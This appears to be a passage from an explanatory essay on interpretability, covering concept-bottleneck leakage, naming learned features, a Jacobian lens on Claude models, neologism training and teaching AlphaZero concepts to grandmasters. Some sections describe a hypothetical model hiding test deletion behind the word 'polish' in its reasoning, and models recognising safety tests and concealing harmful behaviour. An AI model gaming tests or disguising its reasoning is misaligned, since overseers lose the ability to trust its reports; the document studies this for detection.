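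An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the only concept is "fur", and the first stage gives every cat a score of 0.98 and every dog a score of 0.92. The second stage computes z = 100 × (0.95 − score) and converts it into a probability of "dog" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Animal | True "fur" | Score | Rounded score | z | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
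| Cat | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | −3 | 5% |
| Dog | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 3 | 95% |

The rounded scores and the output are correct for every animal, so anyone who checks them will find no errors. But a reader who sees "fur: yes" for both animals would expect the network to guess, and she wouldn't know why it is always right. The decimals wouldn't help her much, since she would probably take 0.92 to mean that the fur was a little harder to see.

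Now suppose she corrects the dog's "fur" score from its nearly correct value to exactly 1, its true value. Then z is −5, the probability of "dog" falls below 1%, and the correction has made the network misclassify the dog as a cat.

Joint training rewards this arrangement. The standard penalty for giving a score s to a concept that is present is −ln s. If every animal had a score of 0.98, the average concept penalty would be 0.020. Lowering the dogs' scores to 0.92 raises that average to 0.052, but it also reduces the penalty for output errors from 0.693, the value for pure guessing, to 0.049. If the two penalties have equal weight, the reduction is about twenty times the increase.

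Independent training blocks this particular route because the second stage is trained on a 1 for every animal, so it can't learn to use the information in the decimals. In sequential training, the first stage isn't trained to separate cats from dogs, but its outputs for them may still differ, for instance because long fur is easier to detect. The second stage can then learn to use that difference.

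A fuzzy model's output also depends on its decimals. But in the fever model, everyone with a temperature of 38.55°C is "high" to degree 0.55, whatever illness they have. The network, by contrast, gives two equally furry animals different scores for "fur", so its score must depend on something besides fur.

### Early evidence of leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the effect with meaningless concepts. Each concept recorded only which side of a randomly placed boundary an input fell on. One model learned to predict these labels, and a second model learned the real task from the first model's scores. As the researchers added more random concepts, the second model's predictions improved, until the scores carried most of the information in the original data.

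Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The unrounded scores always gave better predictions, but the rounded ones also improved with more concepts. This is because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million kinds of input, even if nobody knows what the questions are about. A model can therefore perform well with a long list of named concepts even when the names contribute nothing.

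The other 2021 paper used methods that analyse a network after training, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Such methods are better at showing that a label is wrong than that it is right. Marconato and colleagues point out that if one of these methods highlights the pixels of a red sports car, we still can't tell whether the network is responding to "car", "red" or "sporty".

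Leakage also appears when a network is given inputs unlike its training data. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise the shape and size of small white figures that were always in the centre of the picture. They then moved the figures towards two opposite corners. Using only the network's scores for shape and size, they could identify the corner more often than chance, even though the training data had full labels for both concepts.

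### Finding and repairing leaks

Researchers have several ways to measure leakage, which sometimes give different results for the same model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy anyone could reach using only the true concepts. In the cats and dogs example, the surplus is 100% minus 50%, or 50 percentage points. The paper also warns that correcting a leaky model's concepts may make it less accurate, as it did for the dog.

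*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two kinds of leak. In task leakage, a concept's score contains more information about the output than the true concept does:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the score, C the true concept, Y the output category, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true concept "fur" gives 0 bits of information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, while the score gives 1 bit, enough to determine which. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about another concept, as when a score for "fur" also indicates whether the animal has a tail.

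The second measure can find leaks that the first misses. Suppose we add a concept "barks", which is true of every dog and no cat. The true concepts are now enough for perfect accuracy, so no model can have a surplus, but the "fur" score still separates the animals and is still badly named.

Another test replaces the second stage. If the "fur" score means fur, any competent second stage should be able to use it, but extra information encoded in the score's decimals is useful only to a second stage that has learned the code. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) swaps second stages to measure how much a model leaks. On artificial data, leakage was very likely without proper supervision. On CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, the network detected most concepts reliably, though some individual predictions relied on unreliable ones. Leakage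 therefore varies in severity between models, and the worst cases may come from data that researchers designed to expose it.

In that study, training the first stage with several second stages reduced leakage and improved accuracy. A penalty on unreliable concepts also helped, but lowered performance in many cases. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises task leakage during training. The penalty lowered the paper's measure of task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell substantially, although the penalty didn't target it.

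These figures suggest that a leak can sometimes be repaired with almost no loss of accuracy. That probably depends on whether the named concepts contain enough information for the task. A score that measures only fur can't separate cats from dogs, so a repair would have to reduce accuracy to 50% or add another concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add concepts that the network learns without annotations. These concepts have no names, but they can carry the extra information in place of the "fur" score, and a reader can at least see that the output depends on something unnamed.

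Some changes that improve accuracy may make the labels worse. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, so the list labeled "fur" can hold a lot of information besides fur. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these richer representations tend to leak more of this extra information, so the models may be less interpretable than standard concept bottleneck models.

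### Alignment as passing on a name

Marconato and colleagues use these failures to develop a general account of when a machine's variable should be given a human name. They imagine a person and a machine observing the same things, the person with concepts such as colour and shape, and the machine with its own variables. To match names to variables, the person changes the value of one concept and watches how the variables respond. If she changes the colour and a single variable responds in an orderly way, she can call that variable "colour".

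In the simplest case, where each concept can change without affecting the others, they call the machine's variables aligned with hers if each variable M can be written as

M = μ(G, N)

where G is one of the person's concepts, N is random noise and μ is a function that satisfies two conditions:

1. As long as G stays fixed, M doesn't respond when anything else changes.
2. As G increases, the average value of M always increases or always decreases.

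The leaky "fur" score fails the first condition because it changes when an equally furry dog replaces a cat. The second condition excludes variables that depend only on colour but vary so erratically that nobody could follow them. Earlier research concentrated on the first condition, called disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is not enough for alignment.

They also prove that aligned variables don't leak. They claim that zero leakage requires scores with no information about any factor outside the named concepts, but the inequality they cite shows only that scores without such information don't leak. A "fur" score that also recorded the colour of the sofa would show no leakage in a test on cats and dogs if both animals sat equally often on sofas of each colour. Zero leakage on one task therefore doesn't show that the label is reliable on other tasks.

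Alignment, like co-intension, requires words to mean nearly the same to a particular person as they do inside the machine. Marconato and colleagues observe that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to her patient. They don't mention co-intension, Zadeh or fuzzy modelling, so the two lines of research seem to have reached similar requirements separately.

The requirements still differ, and alignment is stricter about what a variable may depend on. The model's "feverish", computed from pulse rate alone, matched the nurse's usage throughout the clinic's records. But it fails the test with knobs because it changes with the pulse even when the temperature stays the same.

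Alignment places looser requirements on scale. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which one variable stores a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and both are aligned. A variable that is always 2°C too low would also be aligned, as would one that falls as the temperature rises. Someone who has experimented with the variables can learn these scales. A nurse who sees only "temperature: 37" can't, and if the variable is 2°C too low, she may send home a patient at 39°C. Marconato and colleagues allow designers to tighten the second condition for a particular application, which a hospital would certainly need to do.

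They also extend the account to concepts that affect one another. People know that heating a piece of metal can change its colour. Suppose a machine has well-named variables for temperature and colour but no connection between them. If a person raises the temperature variable, the colour variable stays the same, so she can understand both words and still mispredict the machine. They call the stronger requirement, that changes must also have matching consequences, an aligned causal abstraction.

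The paper, like work on fuzzy systems, doesn't claim that matching meanings are sufficient for understanding, since readers can be inattentive or overloaded. It doesn't treat perfect alignment as necessary either, because a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs a good match for "red" but may never use "blue". The paper is mathematical and conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much misalignment people tolerate before they make mistakes. It also leaves open how to collect enough judgements from one person, since most concept annotations come from general collections whose creators may have used the words differently from that person.

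### Labels attached after training

Most large language models have no built-in list of concepts. They represent text as long lists of numbers, and researchers have to look for concepts in those numbers afterwards. This adds the question of faithfulness, which is whether the model uses the concepts they find. Marconato and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from alignment. An extracted concept of "fever" may match a doctor's exactly and yet play little part in the model's calculation.

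A common tool for this search is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its value is how strongly it contributes to the state. A penalty during training keeps most features at zero, and researchers hope each of the few active ones will correspond to something a person could name.

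The features don't come with names, so each one needs a further interpretation step, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In a typical automatic procedure, another language model reads the passages in which a feature has its highest values and proposes a label, such as "fever". A scoring model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label's score depends on how well those predictions match the feature's real values.

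This tests prediction from words, with a language model in place of the human reader. That substitution calls for some caution, because in surveys of probability words, models and people assign somewhat different probabilities to words such as "possible".

*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* describes an older test, in which Murphy and colleagues (2012) checked whether the dimensions of a word representation had meanings that people could name. They took the five words with the highest values on a dimension, added a word that didn't belong, and asked people to find it. "Quickly" is easy to spot among "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony" and "toilet". By contrast, in a representation made by a standard mathematical method, the dimension on which "pear" had its largest weight was most strongly associated with "action", "records", "government", "record" and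 "search".

The intruder test and the automatic labeller both start from the highest values, so neither looks for cases in which a feature ought to be active but isn't. The penalty that keeps most features at zero can produce such cases, which researchers call feature absorption. Suppose that every passage about malaria in the training text also concerns fever. A state can be split into a fever part and a malaria part, each of size 1 and at right angles to the other. Two dictionaries can both reproduce it perfectly:

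| Passage | First dictionary | Sum of values | Second dictionary | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever from flu | "Fever" = 1 | 1 | "Fever" = 1 | 1 |
| Fever from malaria | "Fever" = 1, "malaria" = 1 | 2 | "Malaria with fever" = 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a diagonal direction that covers both parts, with a value of √2 (about 1.41). If the penalty depends on the sum of the values or the number of active features, training will favour the second dictionary. The malaria feature has absorbed part of the fever feature's role, so the fever feature no longer activates on any passage about malaria.

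A label can get a perfect score even if its feature is inactive on many of the passages the label describes. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 passages, 100 are about fever, and 30 of those are about malaria. The "fever" feature is active only on the other 70 fever passages. A tester draws 50 passages from these 70 and another 50 at random from the 9,930 where the feature is inactive. In about 86% of such tests, the sample contains no malaria passage, so the label gets a perfect score. But anyone using the feature to find passages about fever would miss 30% of them.

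"Fever other than malaria" would be a more accurate label, but a labeller would have to look at passages that don't activate the feature to discover this. A better test would be to collect passages that a person considers to be about fever, including unusual ones, and check how many activate the feature.

### Words from the model's own vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the separate naming step by starting from words. They studied several of Anthropic's Claude models with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the model's internal state that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later.

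To find these directions, the researchers measured how small changes in the state at one layer affect the final layer. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer. For a state h, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for converting final states into token scores, "norm" rescales the state and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state tends to make the model produce. The averaging is important because a state may lead to a word in one context for reasons peculiar to that context.

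By itself, a label from the lens connects a model's internal state with producing a word, which is not the same as the word's meaning. More interesting evidence comes from experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal before it can answer. The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

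In 50 two-step prompts like this, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, swapping the concepts produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the animal to work out the number, rather than the direction for "ant" simply containing some of the direction for "6".

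These results are relevant to meaning because people also use concepts to draw inferences. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model's answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to match. A direction that merely made the model more likely to write "China" would not obviously do this. The language of the word also matters little. When the model was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its lens readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the character for "long".

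The match was far from complete. Of 192 exchanges involving countries, months, animals and number words, 76 produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. Number words did worst, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the directions for the number words don't match its working representation of them.

A correct label can also lead to a wrong prediction. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. A reader who saw "French" in the readout would have predicted the first result correctly and the second wrongly. To predict the model's behavior from a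 label, the reader also needs to know which tasks depend on the state it names.

A concept's label describes only a small part of what the model represents about that concept. In one experiment, researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of the lens's directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The label "spider" therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to what the model can report about spiders, but not to everything it computes about them.

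*J-Space*, a blog post on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model, a useful start for outside checks. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make sense of some readouts and that readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The reader also can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" how the three are related.

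Some readouts require more interpretation. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in readouts during a model's safety evaluation. The researchers take these words to show that the model recognised the test, and removing the corresponding directions sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model does in tests. But "fake" could also describe a forged document in the scenario, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone which sense applies.

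### Words in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text without any special tool, but its words may not have their ordinary meanings. If training rewards only the final answer, the model can start using a word in a different sense as long as it still gets the answer right. The text would remain grammatical, and a reader might not notice.

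Suppose a model that repairs software writes "polish the function" in its reasoning and then deletes the tests that the function fails. Anyone who read only the reasoning would expect harmless tidying. A single case wouldn't prove that "polish" had a new meaning, because the model might have written one thing and done another. A researcher would need to collect many uses of the word and check what the model did after each one. If it regularly deleted tests after writing "polish" but seldom after writing "tidy" or "clean up", the word would probably have a special meaning.

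She could then replace "polish" with "delete the failing tests" in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If its behaviour stayed the same, that would suggest the two phrases mean the same thing to the model. If replacing "polish" with "tidy" stopped the deletions, that would be even stronger evidence that the model isn't using "polish" in its ordinary sense, because the two words have similar dictionary meanings. The J-lens could add a check by showing whether words such as "delete" appear in the internal state while the model writes "polish".

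## Teaching people and models new words

When a model uses a word differently from people, researchers could change the model's usage or teach people to understand it. For example, if a model writes "polish" before it deletes failing tests, a researcher could train it to use the word in its ordinary sense. She could also leave the model alone, invent a word for what it does, and teach that word to everyone who reads its reasoning.

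Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) defend new words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. One of their examples is an artificial neuron called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume that the neuron responds to what they call sentiment. A new name would remind them that the two concepts only overlap. Like "T3" in a fuzzy model, the new name wouldn't explain the concept, but it wouldn't mislead readers either.

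How often people need new words depends on how much their concepts differ from a model's. The position paper assumes a difference but doesn't measure it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond closely to the internal representations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Existing words may therefore describe much of what such a system has learned, though perhaps not what makes it better than people.

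### What a useful new word needs

According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, a useful word must be general enough to reuse but specific enough to tell the listener something. People would almost never need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and they can use "thing" for almost anything, but it conveys very little. They think researchers need a similar balance when describing neural networks, because a full account of every calculation is too detailed and a table of inputs and outputs isn't detailed enough.

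The concept must also be within the learner's reach. This condition comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Finally, the word should combine with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse", so that people can say things with it that nobody taught them.

An obvious objection is that a long enough description in existing words can explain any new concept. The three researchers largely concede this, but reply that a long description is too cumbersome to repeat and hard to combine with other words. This is a good reason to coin a word, but it supports a weaker claim than their title, because people could still understand the concept in their existing vocabulary and would need the new word only for convenience.

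### Teaching a word to a model

A language model looks up each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) teach a model a new word, or neologism, by training one new embedding and leaving everything else alone:

1. Add a token to the model's vocabulary and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word, such as "single".
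2. Collect questions, each with one answer that shows the chosen behaviour and one that doesn't.
3. After each question, add a request that contains the new word, in the form "Give me a … answer".
4. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of answer over the second.

The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the first set of answers from the second. When nobody uses the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

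The position paper had already reported a simple test of this in both directions. To teach a model a human concept, the researchers trained a new word to mean varied answers. The model, an early version of Google's Gemma, had tended to answer 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, but its guesses varied much more with the new word. To learn a concept from the model, they trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The word changed the ratings only modestly, with "extremely good" answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

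The later paper tests seven behaviours on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, with 2,100 training examples for each. It measures how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples a word closes:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 7 would close 86% of the gap (35.9 of 41.7 sentences).

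### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma to explain its new words, which nobody had defined for it. To check an explanation, they replaced the word in the request with the explanation and measured whether it produced the same behaviour. They call this plug-in evaluation.

| Behaviour taught | New word | Long explanation | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
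| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The words worked well except for long answers. The long explanations also did well, but a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, helped write them by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into an instruction. For the "like" word, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply noticed how often Gemma wrote "like" in its answers.

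The single-word synonyms were much less reliable. For the "like" word, Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These are close in meaning to "single", the word that embedding started from, so the model may have been describing the starting point more than anything it had learned.

A high score in this test doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. The examples of wrong answers were factually incorrect or badly flawed, but the explanation called for random words, strings of characters and a refusal to engage fully. It scored 127% because the test measured only how wrong the answers were, and gibberish scores high on that measure. A person who learned the word from this explanation would not expect it to cover a fluent answer with a false date.

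In an informal trial, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the one-sentence word. Its answer falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it shortened both models' answers, but people wouldn't read it as a request for brevity. Plug-in evaluation therefore shows only whether an explanation works on a model. Testing whether it works on people would require giving it to them and asking what they expect the model to do.

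The new words were also less flexible than ordinary ones. For five of the behaviours, words trained on a single form of request closed 101% of the gap in that form, 75% in other phrasings and 52% when a request combined two of them. Training on sixteen forms raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%.

One experiment used a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer, a concept for which people have no word. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with five examples instead. This supports using new words to control models, but someone who uses the word successfully may still not know which answers Gemini would assign a higher probability.

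Later work has extended the method and found similar limits. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words outperformed a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. When they asked the model to explain a new word, it sometimes made up more words. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a token on written definitions. For an invented tower in Montevideo, the model learned the general idea of a famous local landmark, but its completions of a sentence about the tower's location varied between Montevideo and Buenos Aires.

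*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) points out that the original method trains a word only inside requests and only as something the model reads. Its own method also trains the numbers the model uses to write the word, and adds questions about the trait the word names. This is closer to how people use words, since someone who can follow the request "give me a flattering answer" can usually also say whether an answer is flattering.

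### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught a machine's concepts to people. They looked for concepts that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. Each concept is a direction v in the network's internal state, chosen with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

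v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the state after t moves of the plan AlphaZero chose and z⁻ₜ is the state at the same point of a worse plan. The direction therefore represents something that the better plan has more of, whether or not anyone can name it. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

Most of these directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in the relevant positions, which removed 97.6% of the directions. Then they kept only those they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 directions would survive both filters. The second filter shows only that a concept is unusual in human games, not that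 no human has thought of it.

The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
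|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and with four players it could hardly support a stronger claim. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. They report the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts once.

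The study also doesn't show that the players learned these particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed them to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The researchers didn't run a comparison for the grandmasters like the one they ran for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

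The researchers gave the players no names for the concepts. They found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and described one only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. They acknowledge that other fields may need new language, though chess champions could do without it because they are used to learning from puzzles. Ideas without names are also hard to pass on. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so the results can't show whether two people taught the same concept would learn the same thing.

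### Shared meaning as a result of teaching

Co-intension can develop after a reader first encounters the model, as it does when she accepts a stipulated definition. The claim that interpretability requires shared meaning is therefore compatible with these studies, in which grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero that they didn't share with it at the start. If a reader learns a new word wrongly, she will still mispredict the model, even though the word had no earlier meaning for her.

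The first premise of interpretability in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) is that the user and the model agree on what each concept means. Teaching could bring about that agreement as well as a common language could. The AlphaZero study is harder to reconcile with Michalski's postulate that a learned description should resemble one a human expert might produce. The first grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's 12 moves before the teaching, so he or she would have been unlikely to write down the plans behind them.

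The requirement becomes trivial if we assume that anyone who understands a model must have acquired its meanings, because no experiment could then count against it. We would have to measure the match in meaning separately from understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test for concepts that a model teaches in conversation, in which the person sees new examples and predicts whether the model's concept applies to each. A researcher could then ask the same people to predict the model's decisions. If those who had learned the concept well predicted the decisions no better than the others, that would be evidence against the requirement.

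*Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on symbols that a person and an AI system develop together, argues that a symbol isn't shared just because the AI has defined it. The paper asks for evidence that both sides have adopted the symbol's meaning. The research on Gemma and on AlphaZero each provides only part of this evidence. Gemma learned to respond to new words, but the researchers tested its explanations of them only on models. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, but they had no words for them.

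### The cost of teaching, and how to check it

Learning a model's concepts may take more skill and time than ordinary users have. The grandmasters needed only about four worked examples per concept, but they studied each at length, and the researchers chose them because probably only the best players can grasp such ideas. Automatic explanations can't yet reliably reduce this effort. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who taught themselves a strategy for choosing informative examples with people who read explanations generated by a language model or written by experts. According to its subtitle, the generated explanations do not yet suffice.

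Teaching a new word is easier to justify when people will use it for years. Suppose a hospital's neural network has learned a pattern of temperature, pulse and cough that predicts who will need a bed, and no existing term covers it. The staff call it "glim". An afternoon of training would be reasonable for a nurse who will see the word on every shift, but not for a patient who will see it once on a discharge letter. The patient needs a description in familiar words, even if it is less exact.

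A second objection is that success on examples doesn't prove that two meanings are the same. If Ana, one of the nurses, would disagree with the network about one patient in ten, she would still sort 20 new patients exactly as it does 12% of the time. It would take 29 patients to bring that chance below 5%. With four examples, the usual number of puzzles per concept in the chess study, it would be 66%. A chess player can also find AlphaZero's move for a different reason. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) set out to measure how well people perform after learning from an AI system and how often they describe its counterintuitive strategy in writing, which would help to distinguish finding the right move from understanding the reason for it.

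The objection is correct, but it also applies to words that people teach one another. Two doctors never prove that they mean the same thing by "sepsis". They find out when they disagree about a patient, and one can then explain or give way. Ana can do something similar with "glim" if the hospital shows her the cases where she and the network differ. She would have to repeat this whenever the hospital retrained the network, because the pattern could change while the word on her screen stayed the same.
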